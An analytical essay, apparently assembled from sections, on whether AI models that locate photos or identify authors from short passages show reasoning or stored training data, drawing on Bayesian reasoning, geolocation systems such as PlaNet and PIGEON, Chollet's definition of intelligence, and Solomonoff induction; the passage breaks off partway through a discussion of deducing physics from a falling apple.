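# Do AI Models' Inferences from a Single Photo or Paragraph Show Reasoning or Stored Knowledge?

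## What the models infer, and the terms of the dispute

Large AI models can sometimes identify a specific hidden fact from very little evidence, such as where someone took an unremarkable photo or who wrote an unsigned paragraph. This ability can be called sparse-cue inference. The models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers train them on very large collections of text and images, much of it from the web. People disagree about whether these feats show that a sufficiently intelligent system needs very few observations, or that the model had already absorbed plenty of them in training. Two cases a year apart, both involving the journalist Kelsey Piper, illustrate the ability.

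### The beach and the column

In April 2025 Piper gave a photo of a beach to o3, then OpenAI's latest model. Scott Alexander described the episode in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Judging by the clues o3 listed, the photo showed tan sand, medium surf, a sparse foredune (the first low ridge behind a beach), a kite and an overcast sky. The model correctly identified the place as Marina State Beach, in the Monterey area of California.

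Commenters suspected a trick. Photo files often carry metadata, which can include the camera's coordinates. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier conversations, and an IP address reveals a user's rough location. There is little evidence to rule out these explanations for the beach photo. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, wrote that the image had no metadata, but he was reporting someone else's test. Alexander doesn't mention any check on Piper's chat history or location, or on whether a copy of the photo was already online.

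The suspicions were reasonable, as a test by the programmer Simon Willison showed. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) gave o3 a picture from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. He had first switched off ChatGPT's memory so that the model couldn't use his past conversations. o3's first guess was Cambria, some 200 miles away, and its second was the right stretch of coast. Willison then discovered that o3 had access to his approximate location, which it gave as Half Moon Bay, next door to El Granada. This made the second guess much less impressive, so he tried photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires with the metadata removed, and reported convincing answers for both.

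Alexander's controls were tighter. One of his test images was an old photo he had taken of rocks on a Himalayan trail and never put online. He re-saved a screenshot of it to clear the metadata and flipped it left to right to make matching against stored pictures harder. He lived more than a thousand miles from the spot. o3 placed the photo in Nepal, just north-east of the settlement of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km, and Alexander had taken it a few miles from there. o3 failed on a college dorm room and a close-up of a lawn. Willison (2025) recounts in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that the player Sam Patterson planted false coordinates for suburban Bangkok in a photo's metadata, and o3 rejected them because the scene looked Andean.

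A trick could still explain the beach result, but the model can locate photos without one. It also does not seem to need the very long prompt that Piper had developed for such photos. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke later ran o3 on 200 images and got slightly better results from a plain request than from the long prompt.

*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes the second case. In April 2026, Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from her own unpublished draft about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People* into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote them. Claude named Piper. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

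The controls are much better here. Piper had memory switched off, used incognito mode and kept no personal information in the account. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and Piper got it again through the API, the interface for programmers, which bypasses the consumer app. She had never published the draft, so the model couldn't have stored a public copy. One small gap remains, because Piper tries unpublished drafts on each new model, and a copy could conceivably have reached later training data through an old chat. But Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a piece of a fantasy novel and a college application essay about 15 years old, and a leak would have to account for all of these.

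A reader who commented under the article worried that Claude might have learned that Kelsey Piper is the sort of person who asks AI models to guess things, which would make her name a good guess for any vaguely similar text. This cannot fully explain the results. In the post of 17 April 2026 that SFist (2026) reproduced, Piper described the authorship test as one of her secret benchmarks, which she reveals only once a model passes. Claude has also named writers with no such reputation. They include the columnist Megan McArdle, whose test FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quoted, and Stevens (2026), a self-described minor blogger, in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude did not name those of Piper's friends who publish little under their own names.

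### What makes a clue informative

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. Each candidate answer starts with a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the evidence. For each candidate one then asks how often the clue would turn up if that candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two numbers, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the new probabilities. With only two candidates, A and B, the rule is shorter:

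odds after = odds before × (frequency of the clue in A ÷ frequency of the clue in B)

Suppose a photo with a flat grey sky is equally likely to come from either of two coasts. If 60% of photos from coast A have such a sky and 6% of those from coast B do, the sky moves the odds from even to 10 to 1 in favour of A. If the figure is 60% for both coasts, the odds stay even. The photo is the same in both cases, so a viewer who doesn't know these frequencies can't tell from the sky which coast is more likely, however closely he looks.

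Astral Codex Ten gives an example of a human getting this wrong in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a Google Street View image comes from. Alexander saw a sign in Spanish, a Spanish-looking church and trees that seemed too temperate for Latin America, and he guessed Spain. The answer was Argentina. He had noticed the right things but underestimated how often temperate trees grow in Latin America. o3 made a similar mistake with a close crop of the Mekong in Thailand that was more or less a brown rectangle. It ranked the Mekong only fourth. Its stated reason was that upstream dams now trap silt and have recently given the lower river an aquamarine tint. Alexander ran the test again and added that the picture dated from 2008. The date made the same brown stronger evidence for the Mekong, and o3 ranked it first, though it chose the wrong stretch of the river.

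Bits give a common measure of the evidence required for these inferences. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so three bits cut eight candidates to one. The Earth has about 149 million square km of land, or about 1.5 million cells measuring 10 km on a side. If the photo is equally likely to come from any of them, identifying the right one takes log₂(1,490,000), or about 20.5 bits.

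But people do not take photos evenly over the land. A popular trail that fits inside one cell might account for 1 in 5,000 of all uploaded photos (an invented figure). A photo drawn from those uploads would then have a 1 in 5,000 chance of coming from the trail, instead of 1 in 1.5 million, and log₂(5,000) is only about 12.3 bits, down from 20.5. Knowing what people photograph supplies the other 8.2 bits without any information from the image itself.

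Real clues shift the odds and seldom rule anything out. A clue's weight in bits is the base-2 logarithm of its frequency ratio. A clue that appears in 80% of photos from the trail and 2% of photos from elsewhere has a ratio of 40, or 5.3 bits. Two such clues and a third with a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 6,400, or 12.6 bits, which raises the trail's probability from 1 in 5,000 to slightly better than even. If three equally strong clues point to a cell that gets no more than an equal share of the world's photos, the odds against that cell are still about 233 to 1. This calculation also assumes that the clues are independent. A grey sky and a grey sea mostly occur together, so they shouldn't be counted as two separate clues.

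The priors and the frequencies both depend on exposure, meaning how much material the model had about a place. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader describes giving o3 a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan, which it placed in Colorado. He guessed that the training data might hold 100 times as many pictures of Colorado as of the Kyrgyz mountains. If the prior had the same ratio, the photo would have to contain 6.6 extra bits of evidence for Kyrgyzstan just to make the two places equally likely. That evidence would also be harder to extract, since a model trained on few pictures of Kyrgyz mountains has only a rough estimate of what they usually look like. Alexander remarked in the same post that Piper's beach and his own Nepalese trail are both tourist spots. He was right to find that deflating, though we can't tell from popularity alone whether it helped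 through the priors or the frequencies.

The same reasoning makes the 125 words seem like more evidence. Piper pointed out that the text is plainly the start of a political column, which greatly narrows the field of possible authors. If a thousand people might plausibly have written it (again an invented number), identifying the author takes about 10 more bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per word. A single extra fact can then be decisive. In a discussion of *claude knows who you are* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that his Claude failed to name the author of a test passage until he told it that the text was British, and then got it at once. Another suggested that this fact helped because the style had already pointed to one online community, and few of its writers were British.

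### Work done beforehand and work done on the spot

A Bayesian answer requires a calculation, which can happen at different times. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasts two ways to organise it. A "memoryless" procedure treats every question as new, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Amortized inference reuses earlier work. The paper illustrates this with a well-known picture of blotches that hides a dalmatian. Most people struggle to make out the dog the first time but see it immediately after that, because the visual system does not repeat the hard inference at each viewing.

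They also tested whether people do this with probabilities. Subjects saw a hierarchy of military officers, some of whom had taken bribes, and judged whether a given officer would defect. One question contained a simpler one as a step. When subjects got the simpler question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28), and in a second experiment they also answered the harder one faster. The correlation disappeared when the harder question came first. The effect is modest, but it is what reuse would produce. Gershman and Goodman stressed that, on this account, people store inferences rather than examples they have met.

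In machine learning, the idea of amortized inference goes back at least to 2013, when *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman) described doing computation upfront so that a wide range of later questions could be answered quickly. The term now also covers a trained network that goes straight from evidence to conclusion. On this view, training on huge numbers of captioned photos adjusts the network until a certain kind of grey rock leads directly to "Nepal", without a new comparison of how common such rock is in Nepal and in Peru. The answer may be as good as one from a full calculation, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model did that calculation after receiving the question.

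Test-time reasoning is the computation a model does while answering, usually as written intermediate steps. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much of it they do. On Willison's El Granada photo, o3 worked for 6 minutes and 48 seconds. It cropped and enlarged parts of the image about 25 times, identified a car's number plate as Californian, noted poppies and an olive tree, and compared several coastal towns. Some of this probably helped, though Willison found 25 crops "a little performative". He suspected that the model takes in images at low resolution, so a closer crop of the plate would give it detail it did not have before.

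That suspicion applies to written steps generally, because the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. Alexander thought o3's explanation of the beach was poor because it relied on features such as the hue and grain of the sand, which fit many Californian beaches. Piper called Claude's reasons for naming her "absolute nonsense". Claude claimed, for example, that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by calculation, are famously fond of the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*. She believes that the models pick up tics in her prose and invent the reasoning afterwards. If so, the naming was amortized, at least in those cases, and the stated reasoning played no part in it. But her only evidence is that the reasons were bad, and a model could also give bad reasons for an answer it had actually worked out.

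### Three meanings of "it was in the training data"

Sceptics often respond to these feats by saying that "it was all in the training data". This phrase can mean at least three things, with very different consequences.

Stored knowledge can mean instance memory, a stored trace of the particular photo or text. The model would then be looking up the answer, and would fail on anything new. Alexander's unpublished trail photo and Piper's unpublished drafts count strongly against this explanation. They do not rule out a similar one, that the model has kept traces of other hikers' pictures from the same few hundred metres of path.

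It can also mean that the model learned a regularity, an association that holds across many cases, such as the soil colour typical of a region or a writer's habits with parentheses. Photos on the web often come with text that says where they are, as a reader pointed out in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, so the material for such associations is abundant. Piper came across what looks like a trace of them in prose. She gave Claude some messages that a friend with little public writing had posted in a private chat channel. Claude did not name the friend. It named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Further passages brought up other mutual friends. No stored copy explains that, whereas a style that a circle of friends has in common does. (The reader who thought Claude was primed to guess Piper would reply that it started from her and worked outwards, and this one episode can't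 exclude that.)

Finally, it can mean that the model learned a method that works on cases unlike any in the data. Piper's long prompt for o3 contains an example, a way to calculate latitude from a shadow. If an upright object of height H casts a shadow of length S, the sun's elevation is θ = arctan(H ÷ S). At noon, north of the tropics, the latitude is 90° − θ + δ, where δ is the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator on that date. If a 2-metre post casts a 2-metre shadow at noon on an equinox, θ is 45° and δ is zero, so the post is at 45° north. The method works even in a village that has never been photographed. But it depends on other knowledge, such as the date. Declination varies between about −23.4° and +23.4° over the year, so without the date, the post could be anywhere in a band about 5,200 km wide.

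In practice the three are hard to separate. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks OpenAI probably trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks because their answers are easy to check. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Such training would teach the model both a method of searching for clues and thousands of regularities in road markings and vegetation.

The dispute is over whether the models used intelligence in place of observation in these cases or drew on observations that people had already made. If learned regularities explain the results, o3 had much more evidence about the beach than a single photo, because many photographers had already recorded it. If reasoning explains them, a model should be able to infer well beyond what others have recorded. A third position is that the models do reason, but by searching and combining what training has stored. All three views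 are compatible with the Marina State Beach case, since many people have photographed that beach. They differ on whether a model could infer facts that have left no such record, such as what a rival intends to do next.

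## The case that the observing was done during training

The sceptics' case can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A clue such as tan sand or a grey sky points to one place over another only for someone who knows how often it occurs in each, and how often people take photos there.
2. The model learned those frequencies in training, from a very large number of photos and captions that people had made earlier.
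3. If a correct guess depends on frequencies learned in this way, it shows what stored observations can do. It doesn't show that intelligence can take their place.

If all of this is true, the beach and column examples give no reason to expect that a model could infer facts nobody has recorded, however intelligent it becomes.

The claim about clues is nearly a restatement of Bayes' rule, but it is slightly too strong. For instance, finding the latitude from a shadow requires geometry but no knowledge of local frequencies. A sceptic can reply that the model had to learn the geometry too, but then "stored observation" covers everything anyone knows and the argument has little content. This problem hardly arises in Piper's two cases. The sky over her beach was overcast, so there was no shadow to measure, and no formula can identify an author from a paragraph.

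The weaker step is to conclude that, if a guess depends on stored observations, it shows only what they can do. A guess can depend on both learned frequencies and reasoning that combines them. The sceptic therefore needs evidence that training data can produce such guesses with little or no reasoning. Some of that evidence comes from what OpenAI may have trained o3 to do, and some from older programs that only located photos.

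### Whether OpenAI trained o3 on the game

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that watching o3 play GeoGuessr felt like his first real evidence of what an intelligence far above ours might do. Daniel Kang, whose reply Astral Codex Ten later reprinted, thought o3's performance should hardly change anyone's mind.

His argument begins with precedent. Systems trained on enough data for a single task have far outperformed human experts since about 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Kang calls these "expert systems", a term that more often refers to programs built from hand-written rules. The amount of data needed ranges from 10,000 examples to billions, depending on the task. Students at Stanford had already built such a system for GeoGuessr.

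Kang then discussed how OpenAI trains its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. This is easiest when a program can check the answers. Photos with known coordinates work well because a program can score each guess by its distance from the true location. Kang's rule of thumb was that if you can think of a task with an easily checked answer, OpenAI probably trained o3 on it.

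The precedent is solid, but the claim about o3 is a guess. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and forum users disagreed about it. One, an employee of Kang's, thought the rule of thumb was overstated, because GeoGuessr is a fairly obscure task and implementing an idea takes much longer than having it. Another guessed that OpenAI had done it, since it requires only web photos with location metadata. A third sent o3 five landscape photos, each with only the words "This picture was taken". In three of the five conversations, o3 tried to work out where and when, which the user took as a sign of explicit training. This is weak evidence, since a place or a date is a natural way to finish the sentence.

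Alexander found Kang's suggestion plausible, but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored almost as well as the reasoning models on DeepGuessr, a benchmark for this kind of task. He expected OpenAI to have given these two models less training after the initial pass over web data, and probably not enough to include GeoGuessr. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten added that his team had tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-4V on the game in 2024, and that GPT-4o was more accurate when they told it not to write out its reasoning. The commenter suspected that a model trained on images and text together can guess locations without special practice.

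These reports count against Kang's guess about o3, but they support his conclusion. If models with no special training and little written reasoning do nearly as well, most of the skill came from ordinary training data. The evidence is informal, though, and outsiders don't know what tasks GPT-4o was trained on either.

Hugging Face's *How to turn a game into an RL environment the technical intuition* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters until it outscored gpt-5.4-mini and claude-haiku-4.5 at GeoGuessr. So the training Kang had in mind is feasible, even for a model that is small by current standards.

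### Programs that only locate photos

The older programs are better evidence because their makers published what went into them. The newest dates from 2023, so none is current technology. They matter because they located photos without any general ability to reason.

In *IM2GPS*, Hays and Efros (2008) used what they called "purely data-driven scene matching". They collected over 6 million GPS-tagged photos from Flickr, and their program computed numerical summaries of each photo's colour, texture, straight lines and layout. Given a new photo, it found the stored photo with the most similar summaries and copied its coordinates. Efros told Carnegie Mellon, his university, that the program only found photos that looked alike and didn't identify what they depicted. Its mistakes fit that description. For example, it found the Sydney Opera House similar to a hotel in Mississippi, according to a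 Carnegie Mellon press release (2008).

This crude method placed 16% of 237 test photos within 200 km of the right spot, compared with about 1% for random guessing. In *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, Hays and Efros (2015) then shrank the database to see how much the result depended on its size. With 90 stored photos, the program did no better than chance. Its accuracy doubled when the database grew from 600,000 photos to 6 million.

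In 58% of the correct guesses, the matching photo showed the same scene. That is close to instance memory, even though Hays and Efros had removed every database photo by the photographers in the test set. The other correct guesses came from different scenes in the same area, so the database also contained usable regularities that were finer than broad types of landscape. A program that always recognised the type, such as city, forest or savanna, and picked a random photo of that type would have succeeded only about 2% of the time. Hays and Efros concluded that the program's advantage over people was "its large visual memory".

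Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) replaced the lookup with a trained neural network in *PlaNet*, nine years before Piper showed o3 her beach photo. They gathered 126 million photos with location metadata from across the web and used 91 million for training. They kept splitting the map until no cell held more than 10,000 photos, then discarded cells with fewer than 50. This left 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside. The network took in a photo's pixels and gave each cell a probability. For one beach photo, it gave the highest probability to southern California, which was correct, and some to Mexico and the Mediterranean.

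The finished network took up 377 megabytes, or about four bytes for each training photo. That is too little to store more than a small fraction of the photos themselves, so most of its skill must have come from learned regularities. For example, it had learned that palms are uncommon in Shanghai. When Weyand and his colleagues covered the palm trees in a photo of the city, the network became more confident that the photo showed Shanghai. In Bayesian terms, the palms were a clue with a frequency ratio below one.

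Weyand and colleagues also had PlaNet play 50 rounds of GeoGuessr against ten well-travelled people, who could not pan or zoom. PlaNet won 28 rounds. A 28–22 result could easily be luck, but PlaNet's median error was about half that of the people, at about 1,130 km compared with 2,320 km. Weyand and colleagues attributed PlaNet's advantage to its having seen many more places than any human can visit.

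Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, built the Stanford system that Kang had in mind. They downloaded Street View images from 100,000 locations, four per location, for a total of 400,000. They did not start from nothing, however. PIGEON builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that had already learned from 400 million images with captions. It works in four steps:

1. The map cells follow administrative borders, so that places within a cell tend to share road markings and signs.
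2. CLIP gets further training on captions that state facts about each location, such as its region, its climate and the side of the road on which people drive.
3. The network learns to predict the cell, with partial credit for near misses. If a cell's centre is d km farther from the true location than the correct cell's centre is, its credit is exp(−d ÷ 75). A cell 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02.
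4. For a new location, PIGEON takes the five likeliest cells, compares the images with clusters of training images from those cells, and gives the coordinates of the best match.

Because of the last step, every answer PIGEON gives is the location of a stored training image. Haas and colleagues tested the system by removing one component at a time. Without the comparison to stored images, the share of guesses within 1 km fell from 4.8% to 1.3%, while the share in the right country barely changed, from 91.8% to 91.1%. Learned regularities were usually enough to find the country, and stored examples helped narrow down the spot.

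In a blind experiment over 458 matches, PIGEON outperformed players in GeoGuessr's top division, the best 0.01% of players. It then won all six games against one of the world's best professionals.

The accuracy figures for the three programs are not strictly comparable. IM2GPS and PlaNet were tested on the same 237 Flickr photos, while PIGEON was tested on 5,000 Street View locations, with four views of each.

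| Program | Photos used to build it | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS (2008) | about 6.5 million | 16% | 25% |
| PlaNet (2016) | 91 million | 37.6% | 53.6% |
| PIGEON (2023) | 400,000, plus CLIP's 400 million | 78.3% | 94.5% |

PIGEOTTO, a sister model to PIGEON, is the best evidence that such programs do more than recognise places they have already seen. Haas and colleagues trained it on about 4.5 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia, with no Street View images, and then tested it on Street View. About 92% of the test locations were at least 100 metres from any Flickr training photo. PIGEOTTO still placed 31% of the test locations within 200 km and 66% within 750 km, so the regularities it learned evidently carry over to new places.

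This largely closes the gap in the sceptic's argument, at least for rough locations. A program with a great deal of data and a fixed procedure can beat a leading player, so a good guess is not in itself a sign of general reasoning. o3 may still reach its guesses differently. It came within a few miles with Alexander's single picture of rocks, while PIGEON's median error was 44 km even with four views of a street. But that was one photo, taken near a famous trek, and o3 may well have had much more data than PIGEON. None of the three programs deals with naming authors.

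### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives the sceptic a more general principle. He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has met. By priors he means knowledge built in before any learning, so the training priors of a model like o3 count as experience. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

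So a test of skill alone can mislead. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like, either by programming in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. His example is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would still be useless at anything else. IM2GPS is very nearly such a table, with photos as the situations and coordinates as the responses.

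Chollet also distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces. A trained network that no longer changes is a skill program. If an engineer works out how to solve a puzzle and writes the solution as code, the intelligence was the engineer's, and the code only records the result. Likewise, any intelligence behind PlaNet lies in the training procedure and the people who designed it, and the finished network just applies the results of that training.

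This principle is harder to apply to o3 and Claude. If o3 named the beach by running a learned mapping from images to places, it showed skill, but before calling it intelligent we would have to know how much data it needed to learn that skill, and nobody outside OpenAI knows. But o3 can also follow new instructions, crop an image and use a hint, so it may acquire some skill during a conversation, which PlaNet could not. A fair test would use tasks whose answers aren't in the training data, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose.

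His measure also depends on which training data is counted. PIGEON did far better than PlaNet, and it used less than a hundredth as much data if only its 400,000 Street View images are counted, but more than four times as much if CLIP's 400 million images are included. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) raises a similar problem with comparing agents by Chollet's definition, which requires deciding how to weigh built-in structure against experience. Its example is language, for which humans may have an inborn advantage.

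Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid. One that he quotes, from a 2007 survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, makes intelligence the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, how o3 acquired its skill hardly matters. But the choice of definition only determines whether a model is called "intelligent". Whether the model can manage with few observations is a question about efficiency under either definition.

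### Human experts store observations too

The sceptic's premises also apply to people. Sam Patterson, the GeoGuessr player who tried to fool o3 with false coordinates, told Willison that he keeps a flashcard deck with hundreds of entries on road lines, power poles, bollards, architecture and licence plates. Trevor Rainbolt, a famous player who can place some streets within seconds, relies on much the same clues. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also knows which Google car covered which region on which day. Even the amateurs who played against PlaNet knew that Street View does not cover China and used this to rule out much of the map.

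Patterson's clues work only because he knows how common they are in each country, which he learned from earlier observations. If relying on earlier observations made o3's guesses mere stored knowledge, the same would be true of his. If the argument is meant to show that o3 isn't intelligent, it would also apply to expert players and to doctors who recognise a rare disease from a rash, and few people would conclude that they aren't using their intelligence.

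Chollet answers this with an argument about chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so anyone who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. A chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. Playing well is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. The argument applies well to PlaNet, but less well to a model like Claude, which can also write code and discuss Ukrainian television, although one could argue that its developers trained it in each of those skills separately.

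The sceptic can more simply drop the claim that o3 isn't intelligent, because the dispute is about whether intelligence can replace observation. Human experts also rely on observation. However clever Patterson is, he still had to learn the bollards. If a photo had no legible text and came from a country whose roads he had never seen or read about, he would have to fall back on climate and vegetation, which he also had to learn about. So the comparison with experts helps the sceptic, since the most skilled people we know of became skilled by observing a lot.

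I think this reply refutes the claim that intelligence needs no observations, but few people would defend that claim. The harder question is how many it needs, because better processing gets more out of the same data. Hays and Efros later raised the accuracy of their program from 16% to 31% without adding a single photo, by describing the images better and adding a learning step that chose among the closest matches. People seem to do even better. At one photo a second, eight hours a day, Patterson would need almost nine years to look through PlaNet's training set, and his deck has a few hundred entries. But he has also spent a lifetime looking at streets, much as PIGEON had CLIP, so the ratio is unclear. Better processing can evidently replace some of the observing, but the three premises don't establish how much.

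## The case that a strong reasoner needs few observations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks a strong enough reasoner could manage with very few observations. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he claimed, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. If it saw how a blade of grass bends, it might think of relativity from the first frame. If he is right, the sceptics' evidence may explain how today's models locate photos, but it doesn't show how much observation intelligence requires.

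### The message in the stars

The claim comes from a short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change one at a time, about once a second, timed so that the pattern reaches Earth. Each star either brightens or dims by a factor of 256, so a change carries one bit. When the changes stop after a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

Researchers find that the bits come in groups of 32, that neighbouring groups are similar, and that the message roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide. The two main theories left after years of work are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit the data they were built on, researchers show bright students the first 32 rows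 and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

The humans in the story stand for the AI. The alien senders are slow and not very bright, and humanity works out their psychology and escapes into their world within three days of the aliens' time. The humans needed few observations, but they had ten years to think about each grid. Yudkowsky likewise says of the apple that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years per frame.

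A story can't show that such a message could be decoded, because its author decides the outcome. Yudkowsky's actual argument is about limits, and he accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions. On average, one more bit rules out at most half of the remaining probability. If the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a combined probability of p, a 1 rules out 1 − p and a 0 rules out p, so the average is 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. A bit adds nothing if it is redundant or uncorrelated with the fact in question.

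But this limit is very generous. Identifying one 10 km by 10 km cell of the Earth's land takes about 20.5 bits, and a 640 by 480 webcam frame at 24 bits per pixel contains 7.4 million. Even if only one in 100,000 of those bits were both new and relevant, about 74 bits would remain. Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently, and said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close.

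### An ideal reasoner with no training data

His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian updating that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines the prior using coin flips. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits instead of a program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of some data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

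M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x

(Each program counts only up to the point where it has produced x.) The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x).

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. A two-line program can print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter, which makes it longer. Both fit the data so far. If the programs were 20 and 40 bits long (invented figures), the shorter one would be about a million times as probable, so the reasoner would expect another zero.

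This prior needs no training data, because it depends only on the lengths of programs. The sceptics' first premise was that a clue is informative only to someone who knows how often it occurs in each place. The prior gives Solomonoff induction an initial estimate of every such frequency, which it corrects as data arrive.

A short proof in Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) shows how much correction this kind of reasoner can need. A prediction's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a correct prediction made with certainty has zero loss and a 50% guess has a loss of one bit. If the true law corresponds to a program of K bits, the reasoner gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true law gives. Taking logarithms of both probabilities shows that the reasoner's total loss is at most K bits more than that of someone who knew the law, however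 long the data run.

Suppose that one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, were enough to describe the laws behind a video and everything else needed to predict it. The reasoner would then have to make at most the equivalent of 8,000 more coin-flip guesses than someone who started with the right program. That is about a tenth of a percent of the number of bits in one webcam frame. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's view, because it shows that the number of extra guesses depends on how complicated the world is, so a reasoner can learn a simple world with few of them.

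Nobody can build this reasoner. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program that a real computer can run, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the program gives the lower probability. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the program never learns to predict it. So every real predictor misses some pattern that the ideal reasoner would learn. The ideal reasoner avoids this problem only because no computer can calculate its predictions.

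The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. As Neth points out, one could design a computer on which the program for ten zeros followed by ones is the shorter of the two. Defenders usually reply that the resulting priors come to agree as data accumulate, and Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of computer, but three frames are too little data to rely on that. If it takes 1,000 bits to translate programs from one computer's language to another's, the two priors can differ by a factor of up to 2^1,000 on the same data. If a computer's language had curved spacetime built in, general relativity would be among the first hypotheses considered, but only because the designer had put most of the theory there.

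Neth adds that a real machine could use only computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, and these do not always come to agree, even with unlimited data. So the ideal version shows that learning from few observations is coherent, but not that any buildable machine can do it. It also leaves open which theories would count as simple for such a machine.

### What a few frames of an apple determine

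A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Since random typing could eventually produce the equations of general relativity, titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would also give the theory a decently high probability. That interpretation is stronger than Yudkowsky's wording requires.

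titotal grants that the first frames would be very informative. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, though infinitely many remain. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, the AI could work out that it is a solid object in three dimensions. The marks near its centre have moved more than those near its edges, some have vanished at one side and others have appeared at the opposite side, and nothing outside the red patch has changed in this way.

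The third frame lets the AI estimate acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame is about 5 mm lower in the second and 22 mm lower in the third. It fell farther in the second interval than in the first, so it is speeding up. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the AI needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. After that, each frame adds less. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could reveal that the first 2,000 did not. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera would.

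At this point the AI knows that things near the camera accelerate downwards at a steady rate, and many laws would produce that. The camera could be on a rocket. The ground could pull on everything with a constant force, objects could have some hidden property like electric charge, or they could simply accelerate downwards by nature. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away, so the cruder rules are simpler.

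Newton's law also requires gravity to weaken with the square of the distance. To check this, the AI would have to see gravity change with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull increases by about 3 parts in 10 million, which no webcam could detect.

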